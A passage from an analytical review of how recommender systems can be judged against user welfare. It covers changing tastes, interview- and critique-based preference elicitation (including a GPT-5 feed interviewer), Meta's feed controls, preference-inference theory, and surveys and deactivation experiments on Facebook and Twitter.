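Judging a recommender by a user's earlier tastes protects her from manipulation, but it also counts against a service that teaches her to enjoy something new, such as documentaries. Judging by her later tastes credits that service, but it could give the same score to one that made her crave videos that make her angry at strangers. A recommender could then score well by making people want whatever it had to offer.

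A cautious option is to judge a user better or worse off only when her earlier and later tastes agree. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's method, with time as the frame. It would count a service as harmful if it left her worse off by both sets of tastes. But the two are likely to disagree after a successful change of taste, because people who come to love something usually rank it higher than they used to.

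Adding up the evenings treats 8 units of enjoyment with her new tastes as more than 6 with her old ones, but utilities that only represent a person's rankings don't support that comparison. We could double all the numbers for her earlier tastes without changing what she would have chosen. The totals would then be 1,200 for service A and 760 for service B. To justify the original numbers, we would need a measure of enjoyment that means the same thing before and after her tastes changed.

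Ashton and Franklin therefore turn to people's preferences about their own preferences. People can wish they didn't enjoy something, or have wishes about their future tastes. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them because he is missing so many dishes. People can also care about how their tastes change. Someone might want to acquire a taste for documentaries by exploring them, but not because a company secretly made everything else harder to find.

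A recommender that could predict a change of taste could ask for the user's consent first. Ashton and Franklin compare this with film classifications, which warn people about a film's content in time to avoid it. The recommender could also show the user the preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred a passion for 1970s musicals from a week when her mother was visiting, she can say that week was an exception.

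Such preferences can distinguish some cases that have identical numbers, without requiring us to compare 6 with 8. If the user wanted to enjoy slow documentaries before she did, and is later glad that she does, her earlier and later wishes both support the change. If she didn't want to crave angry videos, and later resents that she does, both oppose it.

But her wishes about her tastes may change along with the tastes. A person who comes to love gossip may also come to think that there is nothing wrong with it. Ashton and Franklin argue that these wishes are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they concede that a recommender could try to change them and so obtain consent to everything else. If her earlier self opposes the change and her later self welcomes it, we must again choose between them. Asking in advance also has limits, since someone who has never loved slow documentaries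 may not know what she is agreeing to.

### Does recommender research have an account of welfare?

Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field lacks a coherent view of preference, choice and welfare. In support, they argue that the usual description of recommenders contains a moral justification that few researchers examine, namely that a recommender's value depends on how well off its users are, as measured by whether their preferences are satisfied. They think most of the research bases this justification on outdated economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They also question whether recommenders work with genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

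A model may predict choices well without identifying a true ranking behind them. Suppose a user picks the top film in a list 75% of the time, whatever its genre. If the recommender predicts that she will choose thrillers and puts them on top, it will be right 75% of the time. It would be right just as often if it did the same with comedies, because its accuracy comes from the order of the list.

The charge does not fit every recommender model. Kleinberg and colleagues, and Anwar and colleagues, specify how choices can depart from welfare, and they derive different recommendations as a result. But neither group shows that the self it favours should have the final say. Khosrowi and Beck propose an interdisciplinary research programme to provide better foundations. Researchers can't simply take the missing theory from economics and philosophy, because Sunstein and Thaler, Bernheim and Rangel,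 Hausman, and Sugden would each supply a different one.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* defines a user's welfare in terms of net utility and compares following a suggestion with her next-best alternative. This corrects a common error, since two people who visit the same places may weigh the journey against the enjoyment differently. But one person may also weigh them differently at different times. Suppose a user values a gallery visit at 10 and staying at home at 3. If she subtracts 6 for the journey when she plans it, going is worth 4 and she should go. If she subtracts 9 when she has to set out, going is worth 1 and she should stay at home. The definition gives an answer only once someone has decided which figure to use.

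## Can a system help users work out what they want?

A designer who can't infer users' rankings from their choices could ask them what they want, but users who are still discovering their tastes, or who have no ranking yet, may be unable to answer accurately. The designer could also help them work out what they want, as librarians did long before recommender systems existed.

### Requests to a librarian

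The information scientist Robert Taylor argued in 1968 that a person's need for information passes through four levels before a librarian hears about it. It begins as a vague sense that something is missing, which he called the visceral need. It then becomes a conscious need, which the person could describe in a rambling way, and later a formalized need, which she could state precisely. The last level is the compromised need, the request she makes after guessing what the library can provide.

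A request to a streaming service can go through the same levels. Suppose a user is vaguely dissatisfied with her evenings. She realises that she wants something absorbing that won't keep her awake, and after more thought she decides on a slow film about real people. The service has no category for that, so she types "documentaries". A fast documentary about a murder would match her request without meeting her need.

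Nicholas Belkin, Robert Oddy and Helen Brooks (1982) explained why telling people to be more precise doesn't help. People look for information because of a gap or conflict in what they know, which the researchers called an anomalous state of knowledge. To describe exactly what would fill the gap, a person would already have to know what she is missing. The researchers proposed that search systems work from a person's description of her problem rather than a description of the document she needs.

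Librarians deal with the same difficulty through the reference interview, in which they treat the opening request as provisional and ask what prompted it. A reader who asks for books on property law may want to know whether her landlord can keep her deposit, and she will recognise the answer when she gets it. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that social media users often have no specific need beyond entertainment, so they are more likely to move away from their original intention as they talk. An interviewer may then have no fixed goal to discover.

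### Reacting to examples

People often find it easier to say what is wrong with a particular film than to describe a good one, and example critiquing makes use of this. The recommender shows the user an item, she says how the next one should differ, and the process repeats until she is satisfied. Entree, a guide to Chicago restaurants that Robin Burke and colleagues built in the 1990s, recommended a restaurant and let the user ask for one that was cheaper, quieter or livelier. Someone who had not thought to mention noise could realise that it mattered when Entree suggested a loud restaurant.

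The method works only if the examples differ in ways that matter to the user. Suppose she asks for a film under two hours, and the best matches are all fast thrillers. Nothing on the list would prompt her to mention pace. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) proposed adding items that would become the best match if the user had one more preference she hasn't mentioned. If 30% of users want a slow film and 5% a silent one, the recommender should add a slow documentary before a silent comedy.

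The same researchers compared example critiquing with an ordinary search form. People chose an item with one of the tools, then looked through the whole catalogue to see whether they preferred something else. Judged this way, choices made with example critiquing were almost three times as accurate and took only slightly more effort. This is a tougher test than asking people whether they are satisfied, because it shows them what they missed. However, people who had just settled on their criteria by critiquing examples would probably apply the same criteria to the catalogue, even if they had not held them before using the tool.

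### An interview about a social media feed

Critiquing depends on which items happen to appear, whereas an interviewer can ask about things the user hasn't seen. Popowski and colleagues built an interviewer for Bluesky, a social media site that lets people create their own feeds. They argue that custom feeds often disappoint because of an "articulation gap", in which people want control over their feeds but don't foresee the decisions a feed requires, such as how much sarcasm to allow among funny posts.

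The researchers would expect such a gap, given earlier work in psychology. People think they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step, and they tend to imagine things going well when they plan. Users also think of feeds in the terms they know from existing platforms, mainly topics and keywords.

The interviewer, OpenAI's large language model GPT-5, asks one question at a time and offers example answers. It starts with the purpose of the feed, such as learning or relaxing. It then asks which topics belong in the feed, and finally what the posts should be like, for instance whether their tone should be neutral. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The model aims for two or three questions per stage and moves on when it judges it has enough information. At the end, it writes a description of the feed, with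 examples of posts that deserve high, middling and low scores, and the user can correct the description.

To build the feed, the model writes a broad list of relevant topics and discards posts that don't fit any of them. It then scores each remaining post from 0 to 1 against the full description, and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts first. When the researchers combined these two steps into one, posts on a topic the user had excluded could score well because they met her other criteria. The ranking does not use a post's likes, age or author.

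Popowski and colleagues tested the interview on 400 American crowdworkers who regularly used Twitter/X. Each person chose a type of feed, such as sport or news, and, with little guidance, described the posts they wanted. The researchers then randomly assigned them to the interview or to a comparison group, which wrote a second description after reading instructions that covered mostly the same points as the interview, including purpose, topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. Everyone then saw two feeds side by side, in random order, one from their original description and one from the new one. They rated the top 20 posts in each and said which feed they preferred.

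| Source of the new description | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the original feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Among people who had a preference, 62% of the interview group and 54% of the comparison group chose the new feed. The difference was modest but statistically significant (p = 0.028). The comparison group showed no clear preference overall, though the paper's figures for that group add up to only 98%.

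People in the interview group liked 56% of the posts in the new feed, compared with 50% in the original, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more liked post and one fewer disliked post. They found the interview no more mentally demanding, and slightly less frustrating, than the comparison group found the written instructions.

Some of the improvement came from users supplying facts they already knew but had left out, rather than from forming new preferences. One participant had asked for news about "my community" and, when the interviewer asked where that was, said northeast Ohio. Another had asked for sports updates without naming a sport, and got a feed that was mostly soccer. In the interview, they named the American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts leagues they followed.

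Other answers are harder to interpret. A fan of the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners had said nothing about tone until the interviewer asked whether updates should be strictly factual or could include some excitement. The fan chose factual, marked it as essential, and later preferred the new feed because the original contained too many opinions. Opinions may always have annoyed this person, or the fan may have started judging the original feed by that standard only after being asked about it.

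People in the interview group rated even their original feeds lower than the comparison group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting because they had thought harder about what they wanted, but the ratings would also be lower if the interview had given them new standards. Either way, people compared the feeds a few minutes after the interview, using the standards they had by then, so we can't tell from their comparison which feed they would have preferred beforehand.

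The experiment is good evidence that an interview can produce a feed that people prefer when they first see it, but weaker evidence that the interview helped them understand themselves. The interviewer finished by writing a detailed scoring guide, while the comparison group's descriptions appear to have gone to the ranking model as participants wrote them. Some of the gain may therefore have come from giving the model better instructions. Participants may also have recognised which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it. The study lasted a single session, so it can't show whether people would still like the feed a week later. Popowski and colleagues note that people's more specific preferences may also be more changeable.

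An earlier version of the interview did less well. In a study of 102 people, 40% of those who took it preferred the new feed and 38% preferred the original. Yet when these participants chose between pairs of posts, the new feed's ranking agreed with 61% of their choices, compared with 48% for feeds from the original descriptions. Evidently, a feed can rank individual posts better without being better as a whole. One reason may be a loss of variety, since even in the main study some people found the interview feed repetitive. Too many criteria can also obscure the important one, as when someone who had asked for *Star Wars* posts got a feed that included unrelated ones.

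### Plain-language controls on Instagram, Threads and Facebook

Since late 2025, Meta has introduced simpler controls on Instagram, Threads and Facebook. On Instagram, a panel called Your Algorithm shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations. Users can add topics or ask to see more or less of a topic. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated), the panel first covered Reels, the app's short videos, in the United States in December 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026.

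The Instagram panel handles only topics. A reporter who asked it for posts from people they followed got no results, according to Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, although the app has a separate feed for those posts. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, says the company is working on requests about people, moods and types of content. The Bluesky interview went beyond topics because the researchers believed that people's satisfaction also depends on qualities they don't think to mention, such as tone.

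On Threads, a user can change her feed for three days by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). Anyone who reposts the request applies it to their own feed too.

Facebook's version, also called Your algorithm, dates from 13 October 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *'Your Algorithm'* (2026). Users can manage a list of topics and mark a post as interesting or not. Facebook may then ask what they liked or disliked about the post, and they can reply in their own words. This is close to example critiquing, because users react to a particular post and may notice a criterion they hadn't thought of.

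All three apps still rank posts with their own systems. Kumari (2026), in *Tired of AI slop?*, notes that Facebook's systems still determine which content appears. Meta says that Facebook combines what users write with what it already infers from their likes, comments and viewing, but its announcements don't explain how much weight a request gets relative to years of behaviour. In the Bluesky study, by contrast, the description alone determined the ranking.

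Behaviour can also turn a temporary request into a lasting one. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* quotes Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, as saying that users who engage with many of the posts they requested should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them such posts. As with any viewing log, this engagement won't show whether a user has discovered a lasting interest or just found the posts hard to resist.

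There is little evidence on how many people use these controls. Meta's announcements give no figures. Social Media Today predicts that people won't use the Instagram panel because they prefer convenience, but offers no usage data. BetaNews' *Instagram rolls out Reels algorithm control to the wider world* (2026) infers from the wider release that the experiment must have succeeded or still seems worthwhile, though a company might also extend a little-used feature for publicity. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, reports that in June Instagram was testing easier ways to reach the panel, such as dragging down the home screen. This suggests that the company wants more people to use the panel, but doesn't show how many already do.

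A user who can't yet say what she wants has little reason to open a panel and type a request, so low use of the panel wouldn't prove that people are happy with their recommendations. A ready-made list of topics gives her something to react to, but Instagram compiles it from her past activity, so it is unlikely to include slow documentaries if she has never watched one. Tessa Lyons, a vice president at Instagram, says in Good Morning America's *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature* (2025) that users can remove interests the software gets wrong. This option helps only users who can tell which interests are wrong.

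### Does asking create the preference?

An interviewer's questions and examples may still influence people's answers, even though it doesn't display a predicted rating that could anchor them. Popowski and colleagues accept that people often construct preferences during such interactions. Their participants frequently repeated the model's examples, and some copied and pasted them. People may have copied an example because it expressed what they already wanted, or because taking the first acceptable answer saved effort.

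Häubl and Murray (2003) tested whether the attributes a recommender asks about affect what people choose. In their experiment, people shopped for tents in an online store, where software asked how important certain attributes were and recommended tents accordingly. The researchers varied which attributes the software asked about, and those attributes carried more weight in people's choices. The effect continued when people later chose without the software. The order of the recommended tents might explain the first choice, but not the later ones.

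A small change in weights can reverse a choice. Suppose tent A scores 8 for durability and 4 for lightness, and tent B scores 5 and 8. If the shopper cares equally about both, A scores 6 overall and B scores 6.5, so she buys B. If a question about durability raises its weight to 0.6, A scores 6.4 and B scores 6.2, so she buys A. She answered honestly and the software followed her answers, but she would have bought B if it had asked about lightness instead.

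The format of the questions also matters. Kramer (2007) compared ways of measuring preferences that differed in how easily people could see what their answers implied. For example, a shopper can see which features she favours more easily if she rates the importance of each one than if she only rates whole products. People responded better to recommendations based on their answers when the format made their preferences easy to identify. This may have helped them recognise a good match, or they may have learned what they "wanted" from their own answers.

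Kramer's result offers another explanation for the success of the Bluesky interview. Someone who has just told an interviewer that she wants short, factual posts with links can easily see that a feed matches this description. She may approve of the feed because it does what she asked, even if she doesn't enjoy the posts more.

Defenders of elicitation can reply that people who write their own descriptions of what they want are influenced too. They borrow categories from the platforms they have used, and list order and autoplay affect what they come to like. So even if an interview shapes people's preferences, it may shape them better than these other influences do.

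Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) provide some support for this reply. They asked people to list their objectives for an important decision, then showed them a longer list and asked which objectives applied to them. People had left out nearly half of the objectives they later said were relevant, and they rated the omitted ones almost as important as the ones they had listed. Some people may have ticked objectives only because they sounded worthy. But if even a fraction of the omissions were real, people who decide without help overlook things they care about.

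Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) proposed a "building code" for judging how well people construct their preferences. Its standards include whether a person has considered enough options and faced the trade-offs between them. By these standards, an interview that raises purpose, tone and sources does better than an empty text box. Popowski and colleagues add that interviewers should present their suggestions as provisional and let users say they are unsure, because people sometimes answer a question even when they don't feel strongly about it.

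It also matters who writes the questions. The Bluesky interviewer asks what the posts should be like, but none of its stages covers how much time the user wants to spend reading them. A user who would rather stop after ten minutes might finish the interview without mentioning it. A company that earns money from attention would have little reason to add a question about time, and some reason to suggest topics that keep people scrolling.

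### Telling discovery from suggestion

A user who discovers a preference and one who adopts a suggestion may give the same answer in an interview, so researchers need other evidence to distinguish them. They could ask again a few weeks later without repeating the model's examples, since an answer that came only from an example should be more likely to fade. But a suggested preference may also last. The tent shoppers carried their new weights into later choices, and someone who has read strictly factual sports updates for a month may have grown used to them. Researchers could therefore interview everyone but give only half of them the new feed. If the preference lasts only among people who received the feed, exposure probably sustains it.

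Researchers could also randomly assign people to interviewers who offer different examples. Suppose 60% of users ask for a neutral tone when the interviewer mentions it, but only 20% do when the interviewer mentions light humour instead. The choice of example then accounts for a difference of 40 percentage points. If the two groups give similar answers, users probably had those preferences before the interview. The interviewers have to suggest different examples, since two interviews with the same language model might agree only because both used the same stock examples.

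A third test would use ratings from before the interview. Suppose a user rates 40 posts and then takes the interview. For pairs of those posts, her original description correctly predicts which one she rated higher 55% of the time, while the description from the interview does so 65% of the time. The interview description has then probably captured something that already affected her reactions, because the interview came too late to influence those ratings. For a fair comparison, the model should rewrite both descriptions in the same format. The Bluesky study can't provide this evidence because its participants rated posts only after the interview.

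If the new description predicts only her later ratings, her standards have probably changed, but she may have thought critically about the new ones before adopting them. For example, a user might approve of a news post, realise in the interview that she doesn't know where its claims came from, and reject similar posts afterwards. Her earlier approval depended on overlooking the missing source. Researchers could test this by having another interviewer argue for posts without sources, such as first-hand accounts of local events, and seeing whether she still rejects them.

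## How can a recommender be judged against welfare when the user's ranking is unknown?

A user who starts a thriller every night may love thrillers, be giving in to temptation, or have no preference. To judge whether a recommender serves her well, a designer has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, but many combinations of the two would produce the same behaviour.

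### One pattern of behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied a general form of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. The planner turns those values into behaviour, and it includes all the person's reasoning, biases and slips. An explanation of the person's behaviour is a pair (p, R), and it fits if p(R) = π, where π is what the person would do in every situation.

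Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward and produces π regardless. For the user who always picks thrillers, at least three odd explanations fit perfectly:

- She values whatever she picks and never makes a mistake.
- She hates whatever she picks and always chooses the worst option.
- She values everything equally and just happens to behave this way.

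More data would not rule these out, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely. Asking the user doesn't solve the problem either, because her answers are also behaviour, and a planner could make her misreport all her preferences.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces the correct explanation needs only a little more code to produce π, by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn π into any of the odd explanations, for instance by giving a value of 1 to whatever the user does and 0 to everything else. The odd explanations are therefore never much more complex than the correct one, and they may be much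 simpler.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If we negate every value and have the planner reverse the signs before it chooses, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer.

The result depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language that expresses the correct explanation in one symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which these small changes take little space. They also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the odd ones, since it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and people disagree about which choices are irrational. This last claim is a conjecture, but even if it is false, simplicity is no reason to prefer the reasonable explanation to its opposite.

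Caution can't fully protect the user if the designer rules out none of her possible preferences. If a thriller and a documentary could each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her, the worst mistake is to show her a film worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a loss of 2. Showing each film half the time reduces the largest possible expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) which implies that no policy can reduce that loss below half of the worst case.

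In practice, nobody thinks a devoted thriller fan hates thrillers. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this kind of agreement about motives that people must share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation. A designer who wants to infer welfare from behaviour has to make some too.

### Assuming particular mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make progress by assuming that, apart from some random noise, people err in two ways. They may have false beliefs about their options, and they may give too much weight to immediate rewards. To model impatience, the paper multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where a higher k means a more impatient person. For someone with k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further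 off, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110, but she takes the $100 when the day comes.

Only some people foresee such changes of mind. In one example, a simulated person wants to eat at a vegetarian cafe, but the shortest route passes a donut shop. If she doesn't foresee the temptation, she takes that route and ends up eating donuts. If she does foresee it, she takes a longer route, which is evidence that she wants to eat at the cafe.

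Evans and colleagues tested this on three trips in which the person ate donuts twice and reached the cafe once, by the detour. A method that allows only for random slips infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. Their model weights many combinations of values, beliefs and degrees of impatience by how likely each is to produce the three trips. It gave a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe. This probability rose when they changed the model's starting assumptions to make high levels of random noise less likely.

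When 50 people judged the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the cafe. That is too close to an even split to confirm much, and even a large majority would show only that the model matches people's assumptions about temptation. The model also assumes that a person's values without impatience are the ones to satisfy. Still, it can reach conclusions that a count of choices would miss, and it allows for several explanations when the evidence is ambiguous. A streaming service could look for similar detours, such as a user setting a time limit or deleting the app every Sunday night.

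### Clicks and ratings

Every common measure of a recommender's quality also depends on an assumption about what users know. Researchers often hide some of a user's past clicks, train the recommender on the rest, and count how many of the hidden clicks it predicts. This count measures welfare only if the user knew her options, knew her own ranking of them, and acted on it each time she clicked. If 8 of her 10 hidden clicks were on thrillers, a recommender scores better for suggesting those thrillers than for suggesting a documentary she would have loved but never came across.

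Ratings given after watching a film are more suitable than clicks for a user who is still discovering her tastes, because she need not have predicted her enjoyment correctly or chosen well. She must still be able to judge how good the film was and report it, even though ratings vary randomly and can be swayed by any predicted rating on the screen. Ratings also cover only what she watched, so a recommender can earn high ones by suggesting films she would have chosen anyway.

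### Asking people which posts they want

Surveys can compare items that a user would not have chosen for herself, but they rely on her knowing what she wants, or at least being able to recognise it in an example.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues used a survey to audit Twitter's ranking in February 2023. For each of 806 recruited users, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

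Overall, people rated the tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets. Among political tweets, they rated those from Twitter's ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower. Internal experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking, so it looks better for users when judged by time spent than by survey answers.

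The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test for what brings people back. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. It is less clear whether such reactions last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments in which Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect of the Facebook and Instagram rankings on users' hostility towards political opponents over periods of up to three months.

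In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person said they most wanted. We can't judge this feed by how much people said they wanted its tweets, because the tweets were chosen on that basis. By other measures, it was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

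Users could only answer yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties by favouring tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. A designer can therefore break ties by another standard without overriding users' answers.

These results describe Twitter a few months before it became X, and X may rank posts differently now. The participants were crowdworkers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Half of the tweets available for the third feed came from the engagement ranking, and a larger pool might have contained civil posts from the other political side that people wanted to see.

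*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a recommender follows people's ideal preferences. The researchers asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They then used the answers to train models that predict both kinds of preference from a person's reactions to other articles.

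In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten, which was either the article they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. They could choose to read it or a random article instead, but everyone eventually read the recommended article, so the later ratings don't come only from people who chose it. The table compares the two personalised methods for the 2,504 people for whom the methods picked different articles. All rows except the first use a seven-point scale.

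| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the article that matched their ideals also said they would pay more per month for the service. A designer who counted clicks or asked about enjoyment would choose the recommender that follows actual preferences, while one who asked whether people felt better off would choose the recommender that follows ideals.

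Khambatta and colleagues conclude in their title that following ideals makes users better off, a stronger claim than their data support. The model of users' ideals was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of their actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Someone who thinks she ought to read about personal finance may also assume that reading about it did her good. To test that, researchers would have to follow her for longer than one article and see, for instance, whether she used the tips. The experiment does show that people can recognise a benefit in something they enjoyed less, so enjoyment alone doesn't capture what they say they value.

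In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) compared behaviour and stated wishes in another way. In late 2024, they gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but didn't engage with those sources more.

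We can't tell from the study how common this gap is. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had a gap, so they excluded the four who didn't, leaving a final sample of 20. Their definition also makes a gap easy to find. They counted one whenever a person engaged with a low-quality post and later gave that kind of content one coin or none. Ten coins split equally among eight posts is 1.25 each, so a person with no preference could give most posts one coin and still count as having a gap. People also had a fixed number of coins to divide among the posts, but could react to as many posts as they liked.

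In the interviews, participants arranged a feed for one of three fictional people. The feeds they made contained about as much political variety as a feed ranked by engagement, whereas feeds based on the Twitter users' stated wishes had filtered out opposing political views. The small pool of posts may explain the difference, or people may find it easier to recommend opposing views to someone else than to read them.

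### Regret and return visits

Felt regret, the wish to have chosen otherwise, requires a user to compare what she chose with what she missed. It is a useful measure when she knows both well, as when she stays up for a thriller and is tired at work the next day. It works badly while she is still discovering her tastes, because she can't regret missing an enjoyable evening she doesn't know about, even though the missed evening adds to her bandit regret.

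People may also regret a sensible choice that turned out badly, such as watching a film that everyone with similar tastes had loved. A service could reduce regret without improving anything by showing fewer alternatives that users might later wish they had picked.

Retention measures whether people stay with a service or keep coming back. Using it to judge welfare assumes that they have a fair idea of what they would do without the service and decide whether to stay on that basis. Staying is a more considered decision than clicking, especially when it means paying for another month. But people also stay out of habit, because they forget to cancel, or because their friends are there. If more users left after a service started following their stated wishes, they might dislike the new recommendations, or they might have found it easier to spend less time there, as they had wanted all along.

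An experiment on Facebook suggests that people keep using it partly for reasons other than a settled judgement of its value. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. These users could then return to their old habits, but their use of Facebook stayed substantially lower. If they had already known how much Facebook was worth to them, and had used it accordingly, a month away should not have made so much difference.

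### Paying people to leave Facebook

Economists can also measure the value of a service in dollars, as the smallest payment a person would accept to go without it. People have a reason to answer carefully if the researchers may actually carry out the trade. The method assumes that people can predict what life without the service would be like.

In an experiment, deactivating Facebook for a month lowered the value users placed on it afterwards, which suggests that their earlier predictions were wrong. Allcott and colleagues conclude that standard methods may overstate how much people gain from Facebook. Users may have learned that they could manage without it, or lost a habit that had made leaving seem hard. Their tastes may also have changed. If they learned something, the later valuation is better informed, but if their tastes changed, we would have to choose between the value they placed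 on Facebook while using it and the value they placed on it after a month away.

The participants' well-being also improved while they were off Facebook. They spent more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends, and they became less politically polarised. But they also knew less about the news. People may reasonably value being informed even if it makes them less happy, so someone who demands money to give up Facebook and then feels better without it has not necessarily made a mistake.

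Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) describe a later, larger experiment in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. Before the 2020 presidential election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the previous four weeks.

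Six weeks off Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations compared with one week off. This would move a person from the median to about the 52nd percentile. The average psychological intervention in a meta-analysis the researchers cite had an effect more than four times as large. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

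In this experiment, Allcott and colleagues tracked app use directly and found that people spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared these platforms with other apps, which may serve users just as badly or well. People who deactivated for longer were paid $125 more, which might have made them slightly happier. The study also excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave, so its results are least informative about the people who value the platforms most.

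Neither experiment isolates the recommender. Deactivation removes groups, event invitations and friends' posts along with the ranking, so Facebook could be good for people while its ranking is bad for them, or the reverse. The payment a user would want for leaving a platform also depends on what other users do. She might want $100 to leave Instagram while her friends are on it, but nothing if they left with her.

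### When a short test favours the worse recommender

Even a perfect measure can give the wrong answer if the test is too short. Suppose we could measure exactly how much a user benefits from each session. Recommender A shows her what she already likes and gives her 0.6 every session. Recommender B gives her 0.4 in each of the first 20 sessions, while it helps her explore, and 0.9 in every session after that.

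| Sessions so far | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 33 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| 34 | 20.4 | 20.6 |
| 200 | 120 | 170 |

B falls behind A by 0.2 in each of the first 20 sessions, or 4 in total, and then gains 0.3 on A in each later session. B needs 14 more sessions to catch up, so any test of fewer than 34 sessions favours A. The surveys of tweets and articles asked people about a handful of items at a time, so they would have missed a delayed benefit like this.

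B can still be worse for her, because she may leave before she benefits from the exploration. If she has the same chance of leaving after every session with either recommender, A is better for her on average once that chance exceeds about 4.5%. A user who signs up for one film festival might be better off with A, and one who plans to stay for years with B.

Longer tests introduce their own errors if people drop out. Suppose all of A's users stay for 200 sessions and get a total of 120 each. Half of B's users leave after ten sessions with a total of 4 each, and the half who stay get 170 each. A comparison of the remaining users favours B by 170 to 120. But averaged over everyone who started, B's total is 87, if we count nothing for what people do after they leave.

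Time can also reverse the ranking in the other direction. A recommender that relies on novelty might yield 0.7 per session for 20 sessions and 0.5 per session afterwards. It would lead A by 14 to 12 after 20 sessions but trail by 104 to 120 after 200. The designer therefore can't correct for a short test by giving extra credit to the recommender that scored lower.

### Simulated users with known preferences

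Researchers can avoid some of these problems by simulating users and setting in advance what each option is worth to each user. They can then run the same user through every recommender, for as long as they like, and compute exactly how well off she is under each one. Most of the simulations of bandits, temptation and filter bubbles work this way.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* applies the method to leisure trips by simulating 250 travellers in an artificial city who go out after work for 60 days. The recommenders learn from feedback for 59 days, and the researchers score them on the last day. A trip's net utility is the traveller's enjoyment minus the cost of getting there, plus a random term.

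The researchers added two filters to a standard recommender. The first allows a suggestion only if it has at least a 60% chance of being worth the journey. The second requires the traveller's expected loss, compared with the best available option, to stay below a limit. When no suggestion passes, travellers choose for themselves. For comparison, the researchers also simulated a recommender that knows everyone's true preferences.

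| Recommender | Average net utility | Trips not worth the journey | Travellers worse off than without a recommender |
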